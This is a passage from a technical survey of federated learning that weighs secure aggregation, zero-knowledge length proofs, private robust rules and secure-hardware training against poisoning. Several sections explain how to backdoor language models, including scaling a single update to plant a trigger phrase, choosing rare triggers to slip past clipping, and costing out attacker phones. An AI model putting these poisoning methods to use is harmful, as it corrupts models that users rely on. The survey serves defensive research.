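| C | 9 | −58 − 12 | 39 |

The three messages add up to 220, which wraps around to 20, the sum of the true updates. Because the masks are random, any single message is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, whatever the update.

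If C's phone loses its connection before sending, the server has 96 + 85, which wraps around to 81 and still contains the masks 58 and 12. To prepare for this, every client splits its secret key into shares at the start and gives one to each of the other clients. Rebuilding the key takes more than half of the shares, and fewer reveal nothing about it. The remaining clients send the server their shares of C's key, and the server recomputes the two masks and subtracts them to get 11, the correct total for A and B.

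This repair creates a new risk that, if C's message was only late, the server can remove the masks from it and read the 9. Each client therefore adds a second, private mask and splits that into shares as well. The server can request shares of a client's key if that client dropped out, or shares of its private mask if it delivered its update. Honest clients never hand over both for the same client. The protocol still works if up to a third of the clients drop out.

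Masking adds little network traffic. Each pair of phones agrees on a short secret and expands it into a full list of masks, so the phones never send the masks themselves. With 1,024 clients and about a million parameters, each phone sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without masking. Bonawitz and colleagues' formula gives a factor of 11 for a LoRA adapter with 12,288 parameters, because the keys and shares are larger than the update, but the total is still only about 270 kilobytes. The larger burden is that phones have to stay online. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) counts five rounds of communication for each sum.

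Bonawitz and colleagues assume that all clients follow the protocol. A Byzantine client that replaces its true value with any other number still sends a message that looks random. *SAFELearning* (2021) states that hiding the updates allows an attacker to submit any parameters.

The server also cannot apply Krum, the median or the trimmed mean if it sees only the total of the updates. For example, the updates 1, 1 and 1 have the same total as 5, −1 and −1, but their medians are 1 and −1, so the server cannot work out the median from the total.

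### Proving that an update is short

Norm clipping needs no comparison between clients, so it is the easiest defence to combine with secure aggregation. Each client only has to prove that its own update is within the limit. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, built a system that does this with a single server. One round works as follows:

1. The server sends the model and a length limit $B$ to the clients it has picked.
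2. Each client trains, shortens its update if necessary, and rounds every parameter to a small whole number.
3. For each parameter $w$ with mask $r$, the client sends a commitment $(g^w h^r,\ g^r)$, where $g$ and $h$ are public elements of a suitable mathematical group. The commitment hides $w$, but the client can't change $w$ afterwards.
4. The client adds a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that the hidden numbers respect the limit and reveals nothing else about them.
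5. The server checks each proof and discards any update that fails.
6. The server multiplies the commitments together, which adds up the exponents and gives $g^{\sum w_i} h^{\sum r_i}$. The clients help it recover $\sum r_i$, as in ordinary secure aggregation. It then removes the masks and searches for $\sum w_i$, which is quick because the total is a fairly small number.

RoFL also makes clients prove that each parameter is small, because the arithmetic wraps around and a proof about the sum of squares alone could miss a large parameter. If the arithmetic wrapped at 101, for example, a parameter of 45 would have a square of 2,025, which wraps to 5.

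The second half of each commitment, $g^r$, lets the server check that the masks add up correctly. In the original protocol, a client could garble the total by using inconsistent masks. In RoFL, the server detects this and starts again with other clients, but it can't tell who was responsible because the check covers only the sum. Attackers could therefore delay training by forcing restarts. If they controlled 1,000 of a million phones and the server picked 1,000 per round, about 63% of rounds would include at least one of their phones.

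The server can set the limit at 1.5 times the median update length that clients report. Nobody has to verify these reports, since a minority of liars can't move the median outside the range of honest reports. The limit shrinks along with honest updates as training progresses.

The proofs require a lot of computation and bandwidth. For 262,000 parameters, a machine with 16 virtual processors took 157 seconds to produce them, and one with two took 514 seconds. The upload grew from about 1 megabyte to 75, and the server took about 20 seconds to check each client. These times and the upload size grow in proportion to the number of parameters. An adapter with 12,288 parameters would take the two-processor machine about 24 seconds, but a language model usually has adapters on many matrices. With a hundred of them, each round would require 40 minutes on that machine and a 350-megabyte upload.

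Lycklama and colleagues found two ways to save time. One is to train in a smaller random subspace, which leaves fewer parameters to prove anything about. The other is to replace the limit on total length with a limit on each parameter and check only a random sample. The server picks the sample after the clients have committed, so clients can't adapt their updates to it. If at least 0.5% of the parameters break the limit, a sample of about 3,700 has a 1 in 100 million chance of missing all of them. The table shows results with 48 clients. The times for the full length check are extrapolations.

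| Protection | Photo classifier, 273,000 parameters | Accuracy | Text model, 818,000 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation only | 21 s per round | 86% | 881 s per round |
| Length limit, full check | 2,250 s | 85% | 5,623 s |
| Length limit, smaller subspace | 208 s | 82% | not tested |
| Limit per parameter, random sample | 131 s | 85% | 1,114 s |

The text model's overhead with random checks was only about 26%, because training took so long. But an attacker could put one enormous value into a single parameter, as in the attack that El Mhamdi and colleagues described. With 262,000 parameters, a random sample of 3,700 would include that parameter only 1.4% of the time. Lycklama and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out, but think such an attack would have to be incredibly sophisticated. An attacker might not need that sophistication just to ruin the model, though steering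 it through one parameter would indeed be hard.

LoRA adds a complication that the tests didn't cover. The random subspace preserves lengths, so a limit on the small update is also a limit on the change to the model. An adapter changes the model by the product $BA$, and if a client alters the two matrices by $\Delta B$ and $\Delta A$, the model changes by

$$\Delta B\,A + B\,\Delta A + \Delta B\,\Delta A.$$

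The larger $A$ and $B$ have become, the more an update of permitted length can do.

### What a length limit stops

Lycklama and colleagues tested the limit against backdoors in two image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for photos. The server picked 30 or 40 clients per round. Some backdoors targeted common images, such as ordinary sevens that the attacker wanted the model to read as ones. Others targeted rare images, such as European-style sevens or planes in Southwest Airlines colours.

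Without a limit on update size, one client inserted the backdoor in a single round by multiplying its update by 30 for the digits or 100 for the photos. A suitable limit stopped this attack for both common and rare images, even when the attacker designed its update with the limit in mind.

An attacker that took part in every round did better. Its success rate stayed below 10% on common images, because honest clients kept correcting the model, but reached 50% on rare images after 75 rounds for the digits and 500 for the photos. An attacker can also make a common image rare by adding a small pattern to it, which raised the success rate by more than 85 percentage points for the digits and 25 for the photos. A trigger phrase would presumably have the same effect in an assistant.

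A simple calculation shows why rarity matters so much. With 1,000 clients, 10 attackers and a limit of 1, the attackers contribute at most 0.01 to the mean in each round. Suppose honest updates undo a fraction $\lambda$ of the accumulated change per round. After $T$ rounds the change is

$$0.01 \times \frac{1-(1-\lambda)^T}{\lambda}.$$

If honest clients undo 10% of the change each round, it never exceeds 0.1, however long the attack lasts. If they undo only 0.1% because few of them raise the subject, the change reaches 3.9 after 500 rounds, compared with 5 without any correction.

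A persistent attack, however, requires control of many phones. To have ten attackers in a typical round of 1,000, someone must control about 1% of all phones, or 10,000 out of a million. Lycklama and colleagues consider this unlikely in large deployments and conclude that the limit is worthwhile. Their conclusion is reasonable if attackers have to compromise real devices, but less so if fake accounts can join the training.

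Larger groups of attackers also succeeded against common images. On the digits, their success rate was close to zero when they made up 6.6% of the clients in a round and above 50% when they made up 26.7%. Training on false data then worked at least 60% as well as crafting updates. The limit therefore removes much of the advantage of tampering with the software, but does little about users who lie about their preferences.

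The attack from A Little Is Enough also passes the check, because its shift is so small that the attackers' update is usually shorter than an honest one.

### Two servers that do not collude

With two servers, the checks take much less computation. A client splits its update of 7 into two random-looking numbers, say 61 and 46, which add up to 107 and wrap around at 100 to give 7. It sends one number to each server. Each server adds up the numbers it receives, and the two totals together give the sum of the updates. The servers can also jointly check a client's update without either seeing it, which avoids most of the computationally heavy cryptography.

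Prio, a 2017 system, works this way. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (Del Pozzo, Desreumaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that Prio assumes all its servers are honest, whereas ELSA, a later two-server design, keeps honest clients' updates private even if one server is Byzantine. In both systems, users lose their privacy if the servers pool their data. An independent party must therefore run the second server. Companies told Lycklama and colleagues that they had struggled to arrange this, even with an outside non-profit.

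*ByzSFL* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses two servers to do more than limit the length of updates. It applies FLTrust, which weights each client by how closely its update matches the direction of a reference update from trusted data. One server sends the reference to all clients. Each client computes its own weight, encrypts its weighted update, and proves that it did both correctly. The second server checks the proofs and adds up the encrypted updates, and the first decrypts only the total.

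FLTrust suits this design because a client's weight depends only on its own update and a reference that everyone has. Fan and colleagues say their software also supports Krum and the median, but they don't explain how a client could apply those rules without seeing the other updates.

In a test with 19,000 parameters, a round of ByzSFL took 38 seconds, compared with 3,224 seconds for a version in which a server computed the weights on fully encrypted updates. Fan and colleagues also report that ByzSFL is faster than RoFL, which they list at 131 and 122 seconds. Those figures are identical to the ones in the RoFL paper, which were measured on different machines, and they are for RoFL's slower versions. RoFL's two faster versions took 26 and 20 seconds on the same task, less than ByzSFL. ByzSFL's uploads are also large, at 128 megabytes for 304,000 parameters, although the proof takes up only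 803 bytes.

The proof shows that a client computed its weight correctly, but not that its update came from honest training. An attacker also receives the reference before it has to submit anything. Suppose it sends an update at an angle $\theta$ to the reference $r$, with all of the deviation in a harmful direction. FLTrust rescales the update to the length of $r$ and gives it the weight $\cos\theta$, so the harmful part that gets through is

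$$\lVert r\rVert \cos\theta\,\sin\theta.$$

This is largest at 45 degrees, where it equals half the length of the reference. FLTrust without encryption has the same weakness, but its server can keep the reference secret, so the attacker has to guess the angle.

### Robust rules on hidden updates

Clients can also do the server's calculations on secret shares. Suppose one client has an update of 3 and another has 5. Each hides its number in a random line, such as $3+2x$ and $5+7x$, and gives every helper the line's value at a different $x$. Each helper subtracts the two values it holds and squares the difference. The helpers at $x=1$, 2 and 3 get 49, 144 and 289. These lie on the curve $4+20x+25x^2$, so the server can work out that the value at $x=0$ is 4, the squared distance between 3 and 5. In practice the helpers also add randomness that hides the rest of the curve.

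BREA, a system from 2020, uses this method to run Multi-Krum. Egger and Bitar extend it to clients with differing data by adding nearest-neighbour mixing. The server learns the distances and uses them to work out each client's nearest neighbours, but it never sees an individual update. The clients don't learn who their neighbours are. Egger and Bitar trained a digit classifier with 40 clients, 10 of them Byzantine, and the data differed greatly between clients. The table shows the best accuracy reached during training.

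| Rule | A Little Is Enough | Inner-product manipulation | Reversed updates | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 74.0% | 23.5% | 45.5% | 62.1% |
| Krum with mixing | 86.9% | 52.2% | 61.5% | 89.7% |
| Multi-Krum, as in BREA | 86.1% | 45.5% | 52.8% | 87.1% |
| Multi-Krum with mixing | 86.9% | 60.0% | 61.1% | 89.3% |

Mixing helped Krum a great deal and Multi-Krum mainly against two of the attacks.

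The distances can reveal more than they seem to. They show which users resemble one another, and a server that secretly controls two clients could learn about specific subjects. If one of its clients sends zero and the other sends a chosen vector $v$, the server knows the distances from any user's update $u$ to both, and can calculate

$$u\cdot v = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert u\rVert^2 + \lVert v\rVert^2 - \lVert u-v\rVert^2\big).$$

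If $v$ is the update that a conversation about a certain illness would produce, a large result suggests that the user had such a conversation. Egger and Bitar's privacy guarantee does not cover collusion between the server and clients, which fake accounts would make easy.

The method also requires clients to send a lot of data. The amount each client sends grows with the number of parameters times the square of the number of clients. For 12,288 parameters and 1,000 clients, that is about 12 billion numbers per round. Egger and Bitar drastically reduce the number of values each client shares. All clients try the same few random changes to the model, measure how much each one raises or lowers their loss, and share only those measurements. When they fine-tuned a language model with 355 million parameters to classify film reviews, each of 15 clients shared five numbers per round. However, training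 took 20,000 rounds, and phones would have to stay connected for several exchanges in each round.

*Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) presents ABBR, a system that shortens the clients' updates, runs a filter such as Multi-Krum or FLAME privately on the short versions, and then adds up the full updates of the clients that pass. On four datasets, ABBR was almost as robust as the same filters without privacy protection. An attacker who knew in advance how ABBR shortens updates could try to hide harmful changes in the parts that the short versions leave out.

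### Giskard: finding a median by counting

Egger and Bitar write that the trimmed mean cannot be made private. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) privately computes a close relative, the median, from every client's answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. It does this without a server and without revealing distances.

In an example with seven clients, the values are −10, −10, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the two clients at −10 are attackers. The first question is whether the client's value is at most 0. Two clients say yes, which is fewer than half, so the median must be above 0. The next question is whether the value is at most 8. All seven say yes, so the median is at most 8. Each question halves the range, and after about ten questions the estimate of the median is close to 1.0. An attacker can lie, but that changes each count by at most one.

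Clients split each answer into shares and send them to a small, randomly chosen committee of other clients. The committee checks that the hidden answer $b$ is 0 or 1 by computing $b(1-b)$, which must be zero. It then adds up its clients' answers and passes the hidden subtotal to a higher committee. The top committee adds random noise for privacy and reveals only the final count. The system tolerates attacks by just under a quarter of all clients.

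Giskard shares the median's problem with users who differ. In a test on handwritten digits with 25 attackers among 100 clients, accuracy under inner-product manipulation was 96% when the clients' data differed moderately, but 18% when about half the clients had mostly one digit. The attackers in this test could see every honest update, which Giskard would normally hide from them, so a real attack might do less damage. When learning preferences, a private median ignores an outvoted minority just as an ordinary one does, but the counts show how large that minority is. If 40 of 100 clients report a value of at most 0 for some parameter, the developer learns that users are split, even though the median is positive.

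Adding noise to the counts also reduces accuracy less than adding it to every update on the device. In a test with 11,850 clients, 24% of them attackers, Giskard reached 63% accuracy under an inner-product manipulation attack. The better of two systems that add noise on the device reached 16% at the same, fairly weak, level of privacy.

Giskard requires clients to exchange too much data for phones to run it for now. Touat and colleagues used a formula to estimate the amount for networks of up to a million clients. With 10% attackers, computing the median of a single parameter would require the busiest client to send and receive 392 gigabytes in a network of 1,000, and about 2 terabytes in a network of a million. In the larger network, an adapter with 12,288 parameters would require about 24 petabytes per round. Compared with giving all the work to one committee, Giskard reduces the busiest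 client's data in a network of a million by a factor of 722 if 1% of clients are attackers, but only by a factor of about 14 if 20% are.

### Sums of small groups

A compromise with much less overhead is to give the server several totals instead of one. The server divides the clients into random groups, uses secure aggregation within each group, and applies a robust rule to the group averages. Touat and colleagues describe SHARE, which does this, and *DSFL* (2025) combines group sums with two servers. The calculation is the same as in bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues used to make updates more alike, but here the groups also protect privacy.

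Group size determines both privacy and robustness. For example, suppose there are 1,000 clients, including 10 attackers, and the server uses the median of the group averages.

- In groups of 10, the attackers can spoil at most 10 of 100 averages, so they can't control the median.
- In groups of 50, they control it if they land in ten different groups out of 20. This happens in about 7% of rounds, and so almost certainly at least once in 50 rounds.
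- In groups of 100, they need to spoil only five averages out of ten, and they manage this in about 98% of rounds.

Safety against these attackers therefore requires small groups, which give each user less privacy. In Bonawitz and colleagues' keyboard example, the total over all clients shows that somebody typed a certain word. A group total narrows this down to ten people. If the server's operator controls nine of them, it can subtract their updates from the total and read the tenth person's. But unlike the cryptographic proofs, this method could run on today's phones, because it requires only ordinary secure aggregation and a server that assigns the groups fairly.

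### Google's one-message protocol

Google announced a new aggregation protocol in May 2026. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) explains that use of the company's earlier versions was limited because phones had to stay online through several rounds. In the new protocol, a phone encrypts its data and sends it in a single message. The server adds up the encrypted messages, and small committees of phones help it decrypt only the total, with noise added for privacy. All of this runs inside secure hardware, which lets outsiders verify the server's code. If the hardware fails, the encryption still protects each user's data.

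The first use is to measure how well Android's on-device safety features work, which involves statistics but no model training. Gascón and Raykova describe no check on what the phones submit. Verifying the server's code doesn't catch false submissions, because a server running the right program will still add up whatever numbers the phones send.

The word "Byzantine" can obscure the difference between kinds of attack. Del Pozzo and colleagues distinguish participants who try to read private data, those who break the calculation, and those who send well-formed updates that sabotage the model. Their protocol tolerates Byzantine servers, including ones that stop halfway or drop messages. It assumes that clients are honest but curious, so it offers no protection against poisoned preferences.

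## Google's keyboard: from updates made on phones to training in secure hardware

Google's Android keyboard, Gboard, suggests the next word using models trained on what people type. It is one of the best-documented federated systems on ordinary phones, though it doesn't learn from preference pairs. For years the phones computed the model updates themselves. In 2026 Google described a new system that trains on servers with secure hardware, which changes what a Byzantine client can send.

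### Word prediction trained on phones

*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google trained more than twenty keyboard models. Each model serves one language and region and has 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters. Google trained the models first on public web pages and then on phones, by federated averaging. Each round needed at least 6,500 phones. The estimated number of phones available ranged from 830,000 for Portuguese in Portugal to 16.6 million for Brazilian Portuguese, so between about 0.04% and 0.8% of them took part in a round.

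*Two Models are Better than One* (2022) showed that updates to such a model can reveal typed words, and Google trained two of the models with secure aggregation to hide individual updates. It trained all the models with differential privacy, which guarantees that one person's data changes the distribution of the output only slightly. For this guarantee, each phone clips its update to a length of at most $C$, and the server adds noise with a standard deviation of $zC$ to each parameter of the sum of the updates. Xu and colleagues used $z=7$ and, for British English, $C=5$. Their algorithm, DP-FTRL, correlates the noise across rounds so that much of it cancels in the running total.

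The number $\rho$ measures the privacy guarantee, and smaller values mean more privacy. For next-word prediction, $\rho$ ranged from 0.25 to 1.86. The privacy protections barely affected quality. US English users picked the suggestions 0.3% to 0.4% less often than with the earlier model, which had no such guarantee.

Byzantine clients can exploit the fact that each phone clips its own update. Xu and colleagues state that the privacy guarantee holds for well-behaved clients, and their published procedure has no step for the server to check an update's length. With secure aggregation, the arithmetic wraps around at a number just large enough for the sum of all permitted updates, so one tampered phone can use the whole range by itself. By the paper's formulas, that phone could move the average by a vector of length up to about $2C\ln d$, where $C$ is the clipping limit and $d$ is the number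 of parameters. For $C=5$ and 2.4 million parameters, that is about 147, whereas honest clients together can move the average by at most 5.

A timer on each phone also limits how often the phone takes part, typically to once every two to six days. A tampered phone could ignore the timer, but even an untampered one can take part more often than most by always being available. In one US English run, a phone could take part up to seven times, while the average was about 1.4.

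Google tries to keep tampered phones out. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, a 2023 white paper, each request carries an attestation token, which the server uses to verify the client's integrity and guard against botnets. The figures above therefore show what could happen if a tampered phone got past that check.

### Replacing the model in one round

In 2018, before these privacy guarantees, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues showed in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that a single oversized update could plant a backdoor in a word-prediction model. They treated each of 83,293 Reddit users as a client, with that user's posts as its training data. The server picked 100 clients per round. In one test, the attacker wanted the model to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

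The attacker starts from the shared model $w_t$ and trains a version $X$ that has the backdoor but otherwise predicts words as before. For $X$ to become the next shared model, the average of the $m$ updates in the round must equal $X-w_t$. By Blanchard and colleagues' formula for controlling an average, the attacker sends

$$\Delta_{\text{bad}} = m(X-w_t) - \sum_{\text{honest } k}\Delta_k \;\approx\; m(X-w_t).$$

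The approximation works even though the attacker doesn't know the honest updates, because they nearly cancel towards the end of training. Suppose a parameter stands at 2.0, the attacker wants 2.3, and the server averages updates from 100 clients. The attacker multiplies the desired change of 0.3 by 100 and sends +30. If the other 99 updates add up to 0.5, the average is 0.305 and the new value is 2.305, close enough to the target. The multiplier also depends on how large a step the server takes, but in the word-prediction test it was 100.

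One attacker in one round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without affecting ordinary accuracy. Training on false data without scaling up the update failed completely in the same test. The successful backdoor faded as honest clients continued training, but slowly when the trigger was rare. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, made up 94% of the model, and clients updated only the embeddings of words in their own data. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) exploits this by changing only the embeddings of rare trigger words.

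With repeated attacks, eight malicious clients among about 80,000 were enough for an average success rate of 50%. Bagdasaryan and colleagues estimate that a similar effect using false data would take 400 clients, according to their introduction, or 2.5% of clients (about 2,000), according to their results section. Attackers using false data would therefore need 50 to 250 times as many clients as attackers who craft their updates.

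### Clipping and a little noise

Clipping removes the advantage of multiplying an update by 100. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested clipping with 1,000 clients per round and found that the attack still worked for some sentences if attackers made up at least 5% of the clients in a round. Tighter limits and more noise stopped the attack but made the model worse at its ordinary task.

The choice of words affects how much clipping helps. For "pasta from Astoria is delicious", the scaled-up update had a length of 53. Replacing "is" with the much rarer "tastes" reduced the length to 27, while replacing "delicious" with the rarer "palatable" increased it to 90. An attacker therefore does best with a rare trigger and a common answer. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks, uses the version with "tastes".

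Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, found clipping more effective. They trained a classifier on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. One attacker, who knew the limit on update length, took part in every round and tried to make the classifier read certain people's sevens as ones. Most honest updates were shorter than 2. A limit of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but limits of 5 and 10 failed to stop it. With the limit at 5, adding a little noise weakened the backdoor further. The noise was too weak to give a meaningful privacy guarantee, and Sun and colleagues offer no rule for choosing the amount of noise or the limit.

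The defence was helped in this test because honest clients had correctly labelled examples of the targeted sevens, so they kept correcting the model, and because digits are a much simpler task than language. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the experiment with Reddit comments. With a limit of 10, three backdoors still worked 60% to 70% of the time. Adding noise reduced two of them only to 57% and 55%.

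Gboard adds more noise, but that would not necessarily stop a persistent attacker. In any one direction, each round's noise has a standard deviation of $7C$, while a clipped update contributes at most $C$, so an attacker who appears once has little visible effect. An attacker who appears in every round and always pushes in the same direction can contribute a total of $2{,}000C$ after 2,000 rounds. Over the same period, the standard deviation of independent noise would grow only to $7C\sqrt{2{,}000}$, about $313C$, and DP-FTRL's noise grows more slowly than that.

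With 6,500 clients per round and $C=5$, this attacker would move the model a distance of about 1.5, if the server applies the average at full size and honest clients don't undo the change. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' backdoors needed changes of about 0.3 to 1.1 before scaling. Their model was larger than Gboard's, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a rare backdoor could survive both clipping and noise. Someone would need to control about 0.015% of the phones, or 2,000 of the 13 million in the US English population, to have one attacker in a typical round.

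### How many phones an attacker can afford

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that most research greatly overestimates attackers. Researchers often assume that 25% of clients are malicious, which would be 250 million phones for Gboard, with its roughly one billion installations. They put the realistic limit at 0.1% of clients training on false data and 0.01% sending crafted updates, which requires breaking into the device. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each or build a botnet, then avoid detection and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Anyone able to do this could probably make more money by stealing passwords.

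They tested shares of this size with simulated populations of 1,000 to 34,000 clients. The table shows accuracy when the server took a plain average.

| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% send updates from false data | 0.01% send crafted updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Photos (CIFAR-10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

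Shejwalkar and colleagues call the plain average highly robust, although the crafted updates lowered the model's accuracy by ten points on the first dataset. Elsewhere they describe a smaller fall, from 85% to between 78% and 82%, as significant for a real product.

Their case for simple defences is stronger. With norm clipping or another robust rule, accuracy usually fell by less than one point even when 1% of clients were malicious. Clipping also didn't lower accuracy when every client was honest. On the photos, it matched the plain average's 86.6%, while Krum reached only 46.9%. The median did better there, at 84.2%, but in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction test it lowered accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% without any attackers. Against false data, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that limiting the number of examples per client worked well by itself.

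These results cover only attacks that make the model worse in general. In Bagdasaryan's backdoor test, the eight malicious clients were 0.01% of the total, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, but the test did not use clipping.

Google trains a separate model for each language and region, so an attacker needs far fewer phones than the keyboard's billion installations suggest. At $25 per phone, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million. The same share of the US English population is 1,300 phones, or $32,500, and for Portuguese in Portugal it is 83 phones, or about $2,100. In Lycklama and colleagues' tests, one attacker among 30 or 40 clients in every round could plant rare backdoors despite a limit on the length of updates. That share, about 3%, would be 25,000 phones in the Portuguese population, or roughly $620,000. A government or a large company could afford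 that, though a lone attacker probably could not.

Software that imitates phones would be much cheaper. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator already blocks fake devices, and say that an operator who can't should fix that before using federated learning. Their conclusion therefore depends on the attestation check as much as on clipping.

### Moving the training into secure hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose code outsiders can verify and whose memory the operator is not meant to read. In a process called remote attestation, the processor signs a fingerprint of the running code, and another computer can check the signature before sending any data.

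Daly and colleagues explained in 2024 why Google wanted to use TEEs. Users could not verify what the server did with their updates, and coordinating thousands of phones in each round caused constant operational problems. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe the finished system. It works as follows:

1. A developer writes the training program in Python. Google puts the program and the fingerprints of the server software that may run it into an access policy, and publishes the policy in a public log.
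2. A phone fetches an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in TEEs. The phone checks that the log lists both the access policy and the key service's software.
3. The phone encrypts its training examples, ties them to the policy and uploads them. It computes no update and doesn't have to wait for other phones.
4. Once enough uploads have arrived, the operator starts the training. The key service gives the decryption keys only to a TEE whose software matches the policy.
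5. The TEE runs the published program and can pass parts of the work to other TEEs after checking their software. In each round, the program uses the data from a batch of phones to improve the model, with noise for differential privacy.
6. Only the results that the program releases, such as the noisy model, leave the TEE unencrypted. The keys expire after a set time, for example 30 days.

The users' data therefore leaves their phones, which the original idea of federated learning ruled out. Daly and colleagues had proposed a new definition of federated learning in 2024, based on users' control over how a system may process their data rather than on where the processing happens.

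The new system reached more people. For a Japanese model, the old system trained for 38 days and used data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones available at some point. Of the rest, 20.5 million never received any work, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all.

Training in secure hardware also needs less noise for the same privacy. Because all the data is available from the start, the program can space each phone's turns evenly and as far apart as possible. The table compares the two systems for an English model after 5,000 rounds of 6,500 phones each.

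| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Most turns for any phone | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between a phone's turns | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier $z$ needed for $\rho=0.232$ | 9.54 | 5.16 |

Google then tested an English model on real users, with 3.5 million phones in each group. The privacy measure $\rho$, where lower means more private, fell from 0.641 to 0.215, and training took three weeks instead of two months. Typing speed and the share of words that users corrected stayed about the same, although Google promises better accuracy in the paper's abstract and in the Google Research blog post announcing the system, *Toward provably private learning from federated data*.

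The largest model trained this way so far has 10 million parameters. Daly, Xiao and colleagues write that much larger models may need TEEs with graphics processors and faster links between machines. Training an assistant would probably require both, even if only a small adapter were trained, because the program would still have to run the full language model on every preference pair.

### What a Byzantine client can still do

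Daly, Xiao and colleagues mention poisoning only in a remark about another system, so the consequences below are inference from the design.

A Byzantine client now sends only data, and the server's program computes the update. The client therefore can't multiply its update by 100, skip the clipping or ignore the timer. Most attacks on robust rules, including *A Little Is Enough*, adjust to the current model in each round, but the client can't do this because it uploads its data before training starts. If Bagdasaryan and colleagues' comparison applies here, an attacker limited to false data would need 50 to 250 times as many clients as one that can craft updates.

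Phones that are always available also lose their advantage. In the Japanese example, training ran for 3,000 rounds with 6,500 phones in each, so each upload was used about 1.1 times on average, whoever sent it. If the number of attackers is fixed, including twice as many honest phones also halves the attackers' share.

Differential privacy now limits a Byzantine client's influence too, because the program enforces it. If the guarantee is $\rho$, then $k$ clients can change the probability of any outcome, such as the finished model containing a backdoor, by at most

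$$k\sqrt{\rho/2}.$$

For $\rho=0.215$, one client can change the probability of any given training outcome by at most 33 percentage points, and three clients by at most 98. For four or more, the formula sets no limit. These are worst cases, and four false users among 11.8 million would normally achieve nothing, but the formal guarantee offers almost no protection against a coordinated group.

A client can still send false preferences for its user, and a tampered phone can invent examples, as in Farhadkhani and colleagues' digit attack. But the server's program can now inspect the data. The access policy allows any Python code, so the program could compute an update from each phone's data and apply Krum, the median or FLTrust without showing the operator the individual updates. This would remove the conflict between secure aggregation and robust rules, at least if the hardware is secure.

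Rules that compare clients' updates would still be awkward to use. With 6,500 updates of 10 million parameters each, the program would have to handle about 260 gigabytes per round, and Krum would have to compute about 21 million distances between pairs of updates. The privacy proof would also need to change, because it relies on clipping to limit how much one client can alter the sum, while under Krum one client's data can determine whose update the program picks.

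Checks that examine each client's data separately avoid both problems. The program could cap the number of preference pairs per phone, reject malformed ones, or count only one pair per user on any subject. It could apply these rules even if the attacker controlled the phone's software.

Publishing the program helps attackers, who can read the defence and design data to pass it. The system lets a developer keep some processing secret, as long as that processing handles each user's data separately and doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. A secret filter would be harder to evade, but it might remove users with unusual tastes, and outside auditors couldn't see whom it excluded.

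Investigating an attack afterwards would also be difficult. If the finished assistant kept recommending one painkiller, the operator couldn't read the uploads to find out why. When a phone uploads data, a policy fixes which programs may process it, so the operator could run a diagnostic program only if the policy already included it.

### When the hardware fails

Daly, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that current TEEs have limitations. The operator, who controls the machines, may be able to infer secrets from side channels such as timing or memory access patterns. A failure could also reveal more than before, because the uploads contain the training examples themselves. In the old system, an intruder would have found only updates, or only their sum if secure aggregation was used.

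An operator might also restart the TEE from an old saved state, which doesn't require breaking into it. Suppose a round releases the sum of all updates plus noise. If the operator could repeat the round with the same noise but without one user, the difference between the two results would be exactly that user's update. To prevent this, Google's key service records the latest valid state. If a program that releases a model every ten rounds crashes in round 206, it can resume from rounds 200 to 205 but not from an earlier one.

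In *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, Takagi and Hasegawa (2025) propose having the phones do this check. In each round, a random group of clients verifies a proof from the TEE that its state is current. A dishonest operator could add fake clients that approve anything, but random selection makes it very unlikely that enough of them end up in the group. The paper gives an example failure probability of one in 100 million. The design needs less trusted code than systems that copy the state across several TEEs, and it can recover after a crash. It protects users from the server but doesn't check whether clients' contributions are honest.

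### Checking the phone's own software

Attestation can also work in the other direction, with the server checking the phone. In 2024, Daly and colleagues listed as a goal that the software on phones and servers should verify each other. Intel's OpenFL already has clients train inside their own TEEs to prevent model poisoning, and the server checks which code they ran before it accepts an update.

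Phones are starting to get similar hardware protection for AI. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) introduces AISeal, an isolated virtual machine that can hold an assistant's database of personal information. It is designed to protect this data even if an attacker takes over the rest of the operating system. If such a virtual machine also recorded the user's choices and signed them before upload, malware elsewhere on the phone couldn't easily change them. This use is speculative, and the app that shows the drafts and registers the taps would also need protection.

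With stronger attestation, an attacker would have to buy real phones instead of running imitation ones. Gboard's token contains no device identifier, which protects privacy but prevents the server from using the token to recognise a phone that has misbehaved before. Someone who bought 83 genuine phones and tapped the wrong draft on each would pass every check on the software.

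## Preference labels randomised on the device: how local privacy helps an attacker

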